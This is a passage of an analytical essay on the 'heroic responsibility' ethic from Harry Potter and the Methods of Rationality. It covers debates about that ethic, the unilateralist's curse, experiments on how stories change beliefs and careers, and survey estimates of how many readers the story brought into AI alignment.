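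These anecdotes are weak evidence about lighting, but Yudkowsky's suggests where the principle works well. The problem had gone on for years, nobody else was in charge of it, and a failed attempt would have cost him only the price of some light bulbs. Conditions differ on a hospital ward, where somebody is already in charge of almost everything and a failed attempt can kill a patient.

One commenter pointed out that a technology that makes the whole world better has to be invented only once, whereas a nurse has to care for her patients every day. She might be unable to be heroic about daily care without turning to its root causes and giving up nursing. If so, the ethic would tend to pull people out of routine and collaborative work, toward problems that a single discovery might solve. Finding a mathematical theory of safe AI is such a problem, at least as its early proponents imagined it.

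### Supporting roles

Dixon-Luinenburg had often heard that she should want something grander than nursing, and she answered in a second post, *The Importance of Sidekicks* (2015). At a CFAR test session, Anna Salamon had talked about having an "aura of destiny", which meant something like seeing yourself as you will be in 25 years, once you have saved the world. This didn't fit Dixon-Luinenburg at all. Then a friend suggested that she might be like Samwise, the loyal companion in *The Lord of the Rings* whose help Frodo needed to destroy the Ring.

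She recognised herself immediately. If someone convinced her that their work was valuable and that they were the right person to do it, she would make sure they succeeded. She suspected that the rationalist community's emphasis on heroes was driving away people like her, and had thought about leaving for that reason. She wrote that there might be too few heroes trying to save the world, but that there were certainly too few capable people trying to help them.

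Yudkowsky endorsed the post and apologised for any part he had played in making people focus too much on heroes. He said that every hero needs a lot of nonheroes, and that he didn't know how to give them their due. Another commenter thought the emphasis on heroes came from loneliness. If only one person in the Shire cares about the Ring, the commenter argued, it should be Frodo, because he would set out alone, while Sam would look for someone to follow. Once many people care, a few effective heroes with good support will do better than a crowd of heroes. By this reasoning, heroic responsibility suited alignment research around 2010, when hardly anyone worked on it, much better than it suits a field of large teams.

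One reader feared that self-described heroes would exploit self-described sidekicks, and thought it would be better to stop talking about heroes so much. Dixon-Luinenburg replied that she craved being useful. She said she had to learn not to give too much of herself, but she faced the same problem whenever the hospital offered her overtime. In her limited experience, leaders were more likely to protect her from overwork than to demand it.

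Dixon-Luinenburg's sidekick isn't submissive. She quoted her friend Sarah Constantin, who pointed out that Sam stands up to Frodo and keeps the mission going even when Frodo is ruining it. Sam cares about the outcome as much as any hero does, so a person can follow Harry's principle without leading. This supports the defenders in the earlier thread. But Dixon-Luinenburg had spent years among HPMOR's most enthusiastic readers, and most of them had told her to be more ambitious.

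### Founders, boards and the race to superintelligence

A would-be hero can do only limited harm in a hospital, but a different objection concerns people with larger plans. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral*, a short essay on LessWrong, compares Martin Luther King with Osama bin Laden. King could have told himself that he was one minister in one church, and bin Laden could have decided that leading a global jihad was someone else's job, but both took responsibility for their causes. The same is true of people who campaign for new housing and of the neighbours who will do whatever it takes to block it.

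Kant made a similar point in 1785 about courage and perseverance, which he thought could do great harm in a person with a bad will. One reader of the essay replied that trying hard to do right is still a sign of moral strength. But the reader also blamed people who don't take care to find out whether they are right, which comes close to conceding the essay's point.

The LessWrong user cousin_it argued that if many people adopt heroic responsibility, a few with destructive aims could do more harm than the rest do good, because destroying things is easier than helping people.

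Wei Dai, a computer engineer well known on LessWrong for his work on decision theory, extended this argument to people who mean well but have biased beliefs. His main example was the race between AI companies to build superintelligence. As he sees it, the companies are forcing an enormous change on humanity, and each thinks or says this is justified because it is trying to save the world. He also argued that heroic responsibility would seem to justify Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in fighting his board's attempt to fire him in 2023, if Altman believed the board was obstructing his mission.

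The most detailed reply came from a commenter who argued that the heads of these companies are seeking power rather than taking responsibility. The commenter thought this was especially true of Altman and less true of Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and that Elon Musk had historically been closer to putting responsibility first. The commenter suggested telling the two motives apart by whether people stay with a problem when it is unfashionable and turn down money or prestige that would distract them. People who mainly want power, in this view, change causes easily because many causes lead to the same rewards.

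The commenter also thought that some kinds of power corrupt less than others. A billionaire can do almost anything with his money, so many people have reason to manipulate him. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm, had enormous influence but only over one narrow thing.

Wei Dai asked whether the difference matters if power corrupts most people anyway. He pointed out that Yudkowsky, who coined the phrase, had proposed building a friendly AI that would take over the world and make it safe. He argued that if heroic responsibility is sound but even Yudkowsky misapplied it, its supporters need to explain what went wrong and how others will avoid the same mistake. His opponent answered that building such an AI had not been an obvious route to money or status when Yudkowsky pursued it. This may show that Yudkowsky didn't want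 power for its own sake, but it doesn't make the plan safer.

A second reply was that the companies are ignoring what Yudkowsky taught. He has also written at length about moral rules that hold even when breaking them looks worthwhile. The commenter quoted a line about Keltham, the hero of "planecrash": "His deontology is not for sale at the price point of failure." (Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results.) On this reading, the hero has to win without breaking the rules, and starting another company in a race that you think will end in disaster is close to the opposite of heroic responsibility. Altman's fight to keep his job doesn't need a special ethic to explain it, since chief executives who founded their companies often resist being removed.

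The textual argument is weaker than it looks, because the same commenter also quoted an HPMOR passage that a reader could take as the lesson instead. In that passage, Dumbledore's rule for emergencies is to do the right thing whatever happens to you, "even if it meant breaking your bounds".

Wei Dai's deeper worry was that heroic responsibility could weaken institutions. People are bad at noticing their own biases, so societies limit the damage with boards, courts and requirements for consent. Someone who believes there are no excuses for failure has a reason to override a board that stands in the way. They are then in a poor position to criticise anyone else who does the same.

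Several people disagreed with Wei Dai. One argued that bad people won't heed a warning against heroic responsibility, so good people who heed it only weaken themselves. Wei Dai answered that he wanted others to stop damaging the norms that restrain bad people, and wasn't trying to warn bad people themselves. Another suggested keeping the ethic and adding a rule against doing anything that some sizeable group would consider very harmful. Wei Dai thought it would be irresponsible to spread the ethic before anyone knew whether this untested rule worked. His critic doubted that the existing safeguards were helping much with AI anyway.

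None of this shows that HPMOR influenced the founders of AI companies. DeepMind was founded in 2010, the year the serial began, so Harry's speech in chapter 75 is very unlikely to have inspired it. Wei Dai acknowledged that the founders might have arrived at an equivalent attitude without Yudkowsky's help. In a separate discussion, he blamed Yudkowsky's research plan more directly. For years MIRI intended to build the first human-level AI itself and make it friendly, and Wei Dai believes that this plan helped inspire DeepMind and, through it, the current AI race. He says he warned Yudkowsky at the time that the plan would probably backfire. If he is right, the damage came from a nonfiction proposal and had little to do with the stories.

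### The ethic's record among effective altruists

Effective altruists have argued about whether adopting the principle leads people to do more good. A talk that kuhanj gave to university organisers and then posted on the EA Forum prompted the debate. Kuhanj read Harry's speech aloud and said that the world would be much better if effective altruists felt more heroic responsibility. Kuhanj thought the movement had become timid since the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors and later went to prison for fraud. In kuhanj's view, its members worried about doing harm and not enough about the good they were failing to do. Kuhanj also set strict limits, including non-violence, and gave advice on meditation so that people could face the world's suffering without being crushed by guilt.

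The strongest criticism came from a commenter who often thinks in terms of heroic responsibility but considers its track record quite bad, even leaving FTX aside. The commenter argued that 100 people who each solve 1% of a problem will solve all of it, but if each tries to solve the whole problem, gets out of their depth and solves only 0.01%, 99% of it remains unsolved. They also thought that the ethic leads people to undervalue management and maintenance, and to leave useful jobs because they can't see how those jobs will solve everything. It can make a bad gamble look good, as when someone decides that a plan would be worth trying with even a 1% chance of success, but its real chance is nearer one in a million.

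The critic admitted that a person with good enough judgement would make none of these mistakes, but argued that people's judgement is poor, so they should lean toward the normal way of doing things.

Kuhanj replied that failures to act do far more harm than failed actions and are harder to notice. Few people, for example, count it as a disaster when billionaires who could reduce poverty don't. Kuhanj had also never met anyone who left a good job because it wouldn't solve everything. Kuhanj thought they disagreed about how well things will go if people carry on as they are, and about whether it is easier to do good or to cause harm. The critic replied that the advice was meant only for effective altruists, and that it would be good if the rest of the world thought more like them. Kuhanj agreed that people who already give a lot of weight to their impact are in real danger of taking it too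 far.

The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. The principle is probably good for people who never ask whether a problem is theirs and bad for people who already lie awake worrying about it. HPMOR's readers included both, but a bright teenager who finished 660,000 words about saving the world and then looked for a way to do it was more likely to be the second kind.

Neither side had counted how often people who took heroic responsibility succeeded. Kuhanj's examples of moral courage included Harriet Tubman, who repeatedly returned to the American South to free enslaved people, and Oskar Schindler, who saved more than a thousand Jews from the Holocaust. People remember them because they succeeded. A critic can list equally vivid failures, but neither list shows what proportion of the people who tried did well.

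Another commenter doubted that anyone can teach the ethic. They had been more driven by a sense of justice than their siblings since at least the age of ten, and suspected that the trait comes from genes or early childhood. If so, recruiting people who already have it would make more sense than trying to produce it in others. One person's memory of childhood is weak evidence, but if the suspicion is correct, HPMOR would mainly have attracted people who already had the trait.

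### The unilateralist's curse

The philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why a group of well-meaning people can do harm even if each of them has reasonable judgement. They considered situations in which any one member of a group can do something that affects everyone. Each member estimates the value of the act, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the act is really harmful and each member independently has a probability $p$ of wrongly thinking it good, then the probability that at least one of $N$ members does it is

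$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

Suppose ten people could each release something harmful, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that the release would be good. The chance that someone releases it is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

Now suppose that at least six of them have to agree. The chance that six or more make the same mistake is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{10-k} \approx 0.00015,$$

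or about 0.015%. The people are no wiser in the second case. In the first, the most optimistic person decides for everyone, and the larger the group, the more mistaken its most optimistic member is likely to be.

The value of $p$ depends on how bad the act is. In one of the paper's examples, the act is worth −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has about a 16% chance of misjudging the act, and the chance that at least one of four people goes ahead is about one half. If the act were worth −3, each person's chance of misjudging it would be only about 0.13%, and the chance that at least one of ten people goes ahead would be just over 1%. The curse is therefore most dangerous for acts that are harmful but not obviously so.

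Nobody in the model is selfish or unusually biased, which makes it relevant to people who want to save the world. A real case occurred in 1859, when Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, thinking they could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed that people in this position should hold back enough to cancel the effect. They can compare their evidence before anyone acts, or demand a more favourable estimate before acting alone. In a version of the model where the act is as likely to be good as bad, the best threshold for that estimate rises from zero for one person to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. They can also let the group decide while continuing to disagree with it. In the example with ten people, even a rule that the tallest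 person decides would cut the chance of a harmful release from 65% to 10%.

Harry's principle allows all of this, and the defenders in the nurse's thread would say heroic responsibility requires it. The trouble comes from the low opinion of other people that usually accompanies the principle. Suppose an act is as likely to be good as bad, and you and nine colleagues each judge such things correctly 90% of the time. You think it is good and all nine disagree. If you trust their judgement as much as your own, the odds that you are right are about 1 to 43 million. If you think their opinions are no more reliable than coin tosses, you can ignore them and stay 90% confident. Real colleagues are never this independent, so the first figure is much too extreme, but whether you act still depends almost entirely on how much you trust their judgement.

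One objection is that progress often depends on people who defy everyone around them. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so a vote among them would have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people remember lone successes better than lone failures, and that the right group to consult may be wider than the people able to act. Past societies may also have been so deferential that a little extra recklessness did them good. Scientists now win prizes for being original and being first, so extra recklessness may no longer help.

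The curse also works in reverse. If any one of ten people can block something good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it bad, at least one of them will block it 65% of the time. Requiring everyone's consent therefore reduces the risk of harmful acts but increases the risk of blocking good ones. Under majority rule, the good act in this example would go ahead more than 99.8% of the time.

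### Publishing a result and choosing a problem

The model fits research best when a scientist is deciding whether to publish something dangerous. Anyone who has the result can release it, nobody can take it back, and the harm falls on people who had no say. American microbiologists faced something similar in 1974, when they had learned to combine DNA from different organisms but didn't know how risky this was. They agreed to stop until they could discuss it together, and kept to that until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines in February 1975.

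The unilateralist's curse is a weaker reason for caution when later checks can catch mistakes, as they can in many scientific decisions. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, gave the example of a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. Many others are running similar searches, so the curse implies that the researcher should hesitate. But the drug still has to pass years of tests designed to find side effects, so the researcher should almost certainly send it on. Similarly, an entrepreneur will probably fail, but society gains when people try. Armstrong thought the curse matters most where such later checks are missing, which tends to happen with rare disasters, poor regulation and new technology, and he thought future AI would involve all three.

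Choosing a neglected research problem is usually closer to the malaria case. If the idea is bad, the researcher loses a few years, and other people can ignore the papers. Requiring a majority vote can do real damage here. Suppose a strange new approach is worth trying, but ten researchers each independently have a 40% chance of seeing this. If each is free to start alone, someone will start more than 99% of the time, but if six must agree first, they will start only about 17% of the time.

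Research on independent ideas also makes it less likely that a whole field will be wrong at once. If ten researchers pursue ten unrelated ideas, each with a 5% chance of success, there is about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. This is a good argument for contrarian research, in theory and experiment alike, and it doesn't depend on any of the contrarians being right. It fails if the work is dangerous, for example if a theory of safe AI also shows other people how to build a more powerful one. The decision to publish is then subject to the unilateralist's curse again.

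These calculations all assume that people make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for people who learned to think from the same stories and essays. If the ten people with the harmful release would all make the same error, there is a 10% chance that all of them are wrong, and a vote among them gives no protection. Shared errors also make neglected problems less likely to be solved. Ten admirers of one author who take up the author's unpopular research plan may feel independent, but they will all fail if the plan rests on a mistaken assumption. Their chance of success is therefore much closer to 5% than to 40%.

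## Experiments on whether stories change beliefs and careers

The arguments about heroic responsibility matter to alignment research only if readers act on what they read. Nobody appears to have tested this by giving HPMOR to some people and not to others. Psychologists and economists have run such experiments with other stories, most far shorter, and usually looked for effects within hours or weeks.

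### What a story does to beliefs

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, tried to measure how far readers get lost in a story, which they called transportation. A transported reader pictures the events, feels strongly about them and stops noticing the room. In the first three experiments, 440 undergraduates read a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed students tended to think that such attacks were more common and that the world was less just. In one experiment, they also circled fewer passages that seemed false to them.

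Green and Brock tested whether people who already thought the world violent found the story more gripping. In a side study of 50 students, beliefs recorded five to nine weeks earlier didn't predict who became absorbed. This is a small piece of evidence that the story influenced readers' beliefs, rather than absorbing those who already held them.

The fourth experiment, with 258 students, is better evidence because Green and Brock varied how absorbed the readers were. The story was about a boy and his dog who are starving on an iceberg and refuse to eat each other. Some students read it as they would for fun, while others looked for words too hard for a ten-year-old. Those looking for hard words were less absorbed and agreed less with the story's ideas about loyalty. Their average agreement on a seven-point scale was 4.65, compared with 4.86 for the ordinary readers and 4.50 for students who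 had read an unrelated story or none.

Labelling a story as fiction made almost no difference to its effect, and readers who enjoy thinking hard were swayed about as much as others. But HPMOR, unlike these stories, encourages readers to argue with it, and many spent days picking apart its plot in discussion threads. If absorption persuades people by quieting their objections, a story that encourages objections might persuade them less, or only by argument.

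Green and Brock's students answered questions straight after reading. The best source on longer-lasting effects is a meta-analysis, *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), which combines 77 experimental comparisons of films, television and radio dramas, with 24,380 participants. Compared with people who got no story or an irrelevant one, audiences moved about 0.24 standard deviations toward the story's message. That would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 59th.

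The average effect was 0.32 in laboratories but only 0.11 in field experiments, where the uncertainty range includes zero. Effects measured after a delay were not much smaller than immediate ones (0.20 against 0.27), although the effect faded in nearly all the studies that measured it twice. Stories made purely to entertain worked about as well as stories made to persuade, so HPMOR could have influenced people even if Yudkowsky wrote it for fun.

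Two of the other results count against the larger claim about HPMOR. First, Rahmani and colleagues note that few experiments have produced broad changes in people's values. Audiences usually change their minds about the particular issue in the story, such as vaccination or prejudice against a minority, and adopting a new way of doing research would be a much broader change. Second, stories had no clear advantage in 14 comparisons with nonfiction with the same content. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main strength of stories may be drawing an audience. If so, HPMOR may have mattered mostly because it got people to read the Sequences, which then persuaded them.

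Their meta-analysis also left out printed stories. Shen, Sheer and Li included them in a meta-analysis of 25 studies of health stories, with 9,330 participants, and found a small effect overall (a correlation of 0.063) but no significant effect for print. Other reviewers have found that the medium makes no difference, and Green and Brock's stories were printed, so it is unclear whether printed stories are less persuasive. HPMOR also gives readers much more exposure than any of these stories. It takes about 44 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and people who read it as a serial followed it for up to five years.

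### A film before an examination

The best evidence that a story can lead people to change their plans, and not just to agree with it, comes from Kampala, Uganda. *Role models in movies* (Riley, 2021) describes how 1,500 students from 13 secondary schools went to the cinema in October 2016, shortly before their national examinations. An assistant at the door assigned each student a film by drawing a ticket from an opaque bag. Some saw *Queen of Katwe*, the true story of Phiona Mutesi, a girl from the city's slums who becomes a chess champion. The others saw a placebo, *Miss Peregrine's Home for Peculiar Children*, which is a fantasy about children with paranormal powers and so is closer in genre to HPMOR.

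The younger students, who were about 17, began their examinations a week later. In the placebo group 27% failed mathematics, and watching *Queen of Katwe* reduced the failure rate by 11 percentage points. The film had no detectable effect on English or total scores. The improvement came from students who had done badly in a practice examination, while those in the top half had no measurable gain. Among the older students, who had a month to prepare, the film raised overall scores by 0.13 standard deviations.

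Riley then followed the students' education. Among the younger girls in the placebo group, 21% stayed at school long enough to take the final examination two years later. The film raised this share by about 11 percentage points, which brought the girls level with the boys. Among the older girls, admission to university rose from 25% to about 37%, though Riley calls this result only suggestive.

These effects are surprisingly large for a two-hour film at $5 a student. Riley tested many outcomes and the larger estimates have wide margins of error, so a repeat of the experiment would probably find smaller effects. In a Kenyan pilot that began in July 2025, the organisers planned to show the film to about 250 students and measure their aspirations, which Riley couldn't do. But according to the trial record on Syfrah (2025), the pilot had no control group, so it won't settle how large the effects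 are.

The effects in Uganda could last even if students forgot the film. A student who fails mathematics can't continue to the upper school, so a little extra effort in one week can decide the next two years. HPMOR could have worked the same way on a reader who finished it at eighteen and applied for a workshop the following month.

But Riley's results give little support to the idea that a story changes what people choose to work on. Students who had seen a girl triumph at chess were no more likely to take mathematics in the upper school, though too few stayed on for this to be a strong test. The students who gained most in mathematics were also unlike HPMOR's typical recruits, who were already good at it.

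### Role models and the choice of science

A French experiment affected students more like those HPMOR affected, although it used real people instead of a story. Breda, Grenet and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls towards STEM?*, studied 19,451 pupils at 98 high schools in and around Paris. (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.) They randomly chose half the classes to receive a one-hour visit from one of 56 women scientists, who talked about their careers and about stereotypes.

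Among girls in their final year of school, the visits raised the share who went on to selective science programmes from 11% to about 14%, or about one more girl in every 32. Nearly all the effect was among girls who were already strong in mathematics. The visits had no detectable effect on younger pupils' choice of the science track, where girls were already nearly half the students.

The girls' reported liking for science subjects didn't measurably change, but they came to see scientific jobs as better paid and easier to combine with a family. Role models who worked for L'Oréal, the cosmetics company whose foundation ran the programme, also had more effect on enrolment in selective programmes than young academic researchers did. So a capable student can choose a different path without becoming a different sort of person, if someone makes that path look attractive and open to them. If HPMOR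 worked the same way, its readers may mainly have learned that they could make a career of saving the world from AI.

Much weaker evidence of this kind gets more publicity. The "Scully effect" is the idea that Dana Scully, the doctor and FBI agent in the television series *The X-Files*, inspired women to become scientists. The Geena Davis Institute, which studies how the media portray women, surveyed 2,021 people online in February 2018 with an advertising company and 21st Century Fox, which owned the series. The institute (2024) describes the survey as the first research to confirm the effect. The Science Museum reports that 63% of the women said Scully had increased their belief in the importance of science and technology. Global Citizen reported that women who watched regularly were 50% more likely than other women to have worked in those fields.

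Selection alone could produce that last figure. In a hypothetical sample of 300 girls, 100 are keen on science. Whatever they watch, 40% of the keen girls and 10% of the others will become scientists. If 60 girls from each group watch the series, 30 of the 120 viewers (25%) and 30 of the 180 non-viewers (about 17%) become scientists. Viewers are then 50% more likely to become scientists, even though the series has influenced nobody.

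The sample adds to the difficulty because people chose to take part, and almost half of them had studied or worked in science and technology, according to Mental Floss' *The ‘Scully Effect’ Is Real*. The article notes that the survey never asked whether Scully had directly influenced anyone's decision to become a scientist. Most of the evidence from HPMOR's readers also lacks a comparison group.

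### Whom talk of brilliance attracts

A story can also put some people off a field. Harry is a prodigy who outthinks almost every adult he meets, and MIRI's recruiters sought winners of mathematics competitions. Research on how academics talk about talent suggests who might find this emphasis on talent unappealing.

Princeton University's *Women seen as lacking natural 'brilliance' may explain underrepresentation in academia* (2015) describes a survey in which Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and colleagues asked 1,820 academics in 30 disciplines how much success in their own field depends on raw brilliance. Fields that put more weight on brilliance had fewer women, in the humanities and social sciences as well as the sciences. The researchers attribute this to a common stereotype that women lack this kind of talent. According to Pacific Standard's *A ‘Brilliant’ New Theory on the Gender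 Gap*, they also considered whether women avoid fields with long hours, lose out in the most competitive fields, or are less drawn to systematic thinking. Beliefs about brilliance predicted the differences in women's representation between fields better than any of these explanations.

The economists Ginther and Kahn disputed this in *Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines”*. When they added each field's scores on the American graduate admissions test to the analysis, the field's mathematical content accounted for its share of women, and beliefs about brilliance no longer mattered. Cimpian and Leslie replied in *Response to Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions”* that the test scores were so closely correlated with one another that the analysis couldn't separate their effects from those of other factors.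 When they avoided this problem, beliefs about brilliance mattered again. The survey covered only 30 fields, so it was unlikely to settle the dispute.

Experiments avoid the problem by changing only the message. In 2017 Lin Bian, Leslie and Cimpian told six- and seven-year-olds about one game for children who are really, really smart and another for children who try really, really hard. Girls were less interested than boys in the first game but not in the second. The following year, with Mary Murphy, they found that describing jobs and internships as suited to brilliant people made women less interested in them. These studies measured immediate interest and did not follow participants into careers.

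HPMOR's message about talent is mixed. Yudkowsky wanted readers to think they could learn Harry's methods, but Harry is plainly exceptional. *Queen of Katwe* is more consistent, because Phiona has to be taught to read, practises for hours and depends on a good coach. Based on the 2015 survey, the ETH Women Professors Forum's *Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions* similarly advises talking less about innate gifts and more about sustained effort.

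If talk of brilliance does put people off, HPMOR and the recruiting around it probably kept some capable women out of the field, along with men who didn't think of themselves as geniuses. The people who remained may also have been more likely to prefer theory. This is only a guess, based on the fact that philosophers and mathematicians were among the academics most inclined to credit raw talent, and agent foundations borrows from both subjects.

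### A trial of HPMOR

The experiments in Kampala and Paris make it plausible that a story could get a student to work harder, or to choose a new path they were already close to choosing. They don't show that a story can determine how someone does research ten years later. Riley followed students for about two years, and Breda and colleagues followed theirs until they entered higher education. Neither study examined whether anyone had come to prefer working alone.

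A direct test would start with several thousand mathematically able students who had never read HPMOR. Researchers would first record each student's plans, fears about AI, willingness to contradict experts, and preferences between proof and experiment and between solitary work and teamwork. They would then randomly assign the students to three groups. One would receive all of HPMOR, and another an equally absorbing novel about a clever student who has no ethic of heroic responsibility. The third would receive the Sequences, to separate the effect of the story from that of the ideas. Five and ten years later, assessors who didn't know which book anyone had received would record what every student was doing.

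The trial would have to be large, because so few people become alignment researchers. If a share $p_1$ of the comparison group enters the field and a share $p_2$ of the HPMOR group does, then an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly

$$n \approx 7.84\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

students in each group. If HPMOR doubled the share from 1% to 2%, this would be about 2,300. If only half of the students finished the book and it had no effect on the rest, the share would rise to just 1.5%, and each group would need about 7,700.

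Measuring HPMOR's effect on research style would be harder still. Comparing only the alignment researchers from each group would reintroduce selection bias. If HPMOR recruited many students who had always preferred theory, the researchers in its group would look more theoretical even if the book had changed nobody's preferences. To avoid this, the assessors would have to compare the working habits of everyone in the trial, including those who became doctors or accountants.

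A shorter version would take an afternoon. Students would read either chapter 75 or another chapter of similar length, then choose between attempting a proof alone and joining a team to test a language model. This would show whether the chapter makes students more likely to choose solitary theory right after reading it, but not whether it forms a lasting habit. Even the full trial couldn't recreate the conditions of 2012, when a reader who wanted to work on alignment had few places to go besides MIRI.

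## Surveys and book giveaways: how many people the stories brought in

Without such a trial, estimates of how many people HPMOR brought in depend on surveys of people who had already arrived. The longest series of surveys covers LessWrong users, most of whom don't work on AI.

### How LessWrong's users found the site

Volunteers surveyed the site's users eleven times between 2009 and 2024. In three of those years, the answers to a question about how people had found LessWrong included these:

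| Survey | Group | Respondents | Came through HPMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Everyone | 1,185 | 262 (22.1%) |
| 2023 | Everyone | 523 | 149 (28.5%) |
| 2023 | In the community for five years or less | 302 | 65 (21.5%) |
| 2024 | Everyone | 260 | 57 (21.9%) |
| 2024 | In the community for a year or less | 42 | 8 (19.0%) |

The share in 2024 was almost the same as in 2012, which is surprising, since Yudkowsky was still posting chapters in 2012 and had finished nine years before the 2024 survey. The higher figure for 2023 may not mean much. Even in a random sample of 260 people, a true share of 22% could easily come out between 17% and 27%. None of these samples was random, so a change of a few percentage points could easily reflect who happened to notice the survey. In 2016, 3,083 people took part. *2022 Survey Results* reports only 186 respondents, 172 of whom answered in the first week,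 so they were probably people who visited the site often. In 2023 the organiser asked people with a following in the community to advertise the survey, and about a quarter of respondents came from outside LessWrong.

HPMOR was the largest source of LessWrong users in 2023 and 2024, ahead of Scott Alexander's blogs. In 2012 it came just behind links from other blogs (23.5%) and Overcoming Bias (22.4%), the blog from which LessWrong grew. Other fiction accounts for only about 1% of survey answers, even when the organisers list it as an option. Max Harms has heard from several people in AI safety who credit his novel *Crystal Society* with alerting them to the risks, but no other rationalist story has had an effect on LessWrong's traffic comparable to HPMOR's.

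Among 2023 respondents who had arrived more than five years earlier, about 84 of 221 (38%) had come through HPMOR, much higher than the 22% in 2012. Perhaps HPMOR brought in an unusually large share of new users in its last years and just after it ended. Or perhaps people who came through HPMOR stayed longer than people who had followed a link from another blog. In that case the later surveys overstate how many users HPMOR originally brought in, but they are still a fair guide to who stayed, which matters more for a field that takes years to enter.

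HPMOR seems to have been even more prominent among people who went to CFAR. One participant in CFAR's 2014 reunion recalls a group looking for questions that would split everyone present in half. The first that worked was "Are you here because of HPMOR?" Half would be about twice the share on LessWrong, which is plausible because Yudkowsky advertised CFAR's workshops in his notes to readers. But this is one person's memory of an informal game, written down about a decade later, and "here" could also have meant the reunion or the whole community.

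### From the website to the field

People who found LessWrong through HPMOR did not necessarily go on to choose a career in AI alignment. In 2012, 659 survey respondents had read every chapter published so far and another 190 had started the story. At most 262 of these 849 readers had come to LessWrong because of it, so at least 587, or about seven in ten, arrived some other way. HPMOR may still have changed how those people thought.

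The story also hadn't made AI their greatest worry. Alexander, who ran the 2012 survey, asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Unfriendly AI got 13.5% of the votes, behind an engineered pandemic (23%) and environmental collapse (14.5%). At least three quarters of the people who answered a question about donations had given nothing that year to the Singularity Institute or CFAR. This isn't very surprising, since the story contains almost no AI, but it suggests that readers who came to worry about AI also needed to be persuaded by something else.

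In the same survey, women made up 14% of the respondents who had come to LessWrong through HPMOR, compared with about 10% of all respondents. Alexander thought the difference was minor, and with so few women in the sample it could be chance. But if a story about a boy genius did put women off, it apparently did so no more than the other routes to LessWrong.

In 2012 only 39 respondents (3.3%) worked on AI or studied it. By 2024 the share had risen to 15.4%, while the share in mathematics had fallen from 9.2% to 6.0%. The proportion who had come through HPMOR was nearly the same in both years, so the shift toward AI can't be due to a growing share of HPMOR readers. The growth of the AI industry is a much more likely cause. In 2023, 82 respondents worked on AI or studied it. If they resembled the rest of the sample, about 23 of them would have come through HPMOR, including some who were building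 commercial products.

The surveys contain little about how people like to work, but the 2023 organiser asked respondents how strongly they identified with various labels, on a scale from 1 to 7. "Contrarian" averaged 4.1, close to the middle, while "rationalist" averaged 5.4. As a group, respondents don't seem to see themselves as rebels, though someone with very unusual opinions may feel ordinary on a website full of people who share them.

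Most people who read HPMOR don't appear in any of these figures. The three surveys counted 468 people who came to LessWrong through the story, some of them more than once. Even if the real number was ten times as large and HPMOR had only 100,000 readers, which is less than Alexander's estimate, fewer than 5% of them would have ended up on LessWrong. The organiser of the 2023 survey found the site through HPMOR, but most readers probably responded more like a woman the organiser once went on a date with, who had read the story among many other pieces of Harry Potter fan fiction and wasn't at all interested in LessWrong.

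### A survey by invitation

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed a group much closer to alignment research to learn what had led promising people into longtermist work, which aims to improve the distant future, for example by reducing the risks from AI or engineered pandemics. Nobody could volunteer; staff asked well-connected people in each field to recommend others whose careers seemed especially valuable. As a rough test, the adviser should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the candidate in the field.

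The staff invited 242 people and offered each of them $200. Although the questions took perhaps three hours, 217 people answered, so refusals are a small concern. The choice of whom to invite is a bigger problem, because some of the advisers worked for organisations that the survey asked about, and advisers could recommend only people they had noticed.

Respondents first described, in their own words, what had made them likely to do more good than people of similar ability and background, and chose the four most important factors. They then rated how much each of 34 organisations, written works and meeting places connected with effective altruism had helped or hindered them. Open Philanthropy converted the ratings to points, with 1 for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", and the equivalent negative scores for harm. It also calculated a version that gave more weight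 to people with more promising careers.

Yudkowsky's writings had roughly as much reported effect on these people as some entire organisations did. Eli Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, put them in the top group, alongside the works of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer, local and university EA groups, and three organisations: the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Bostrom's institute at Oxford. CFAR, LessWrong and OpenAI did as well on some measures but worse on others.

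Yudkowsky had written much besides HPMOR, however, and respondents were supposed to credit the Sequences to him rather than to LessWrong. No item on the list got more than 10% of the points, so HPMOR's share must have been below 10%.

Written works as a whole also got less credit than organisations. Of the credit given to items on the list, organisations received 60–70%, books and blog posts 20–30%, and groups and discussion sites 10–20%. When Rose included direct contact with particular people, such as a conversation or some advice, the shares were roughly 40% for organisations, 30% for people, 15% for written works and 10% for groups. In one comparison, giving extra weight to the people with the most promising careers slightly reduced the share of written works.

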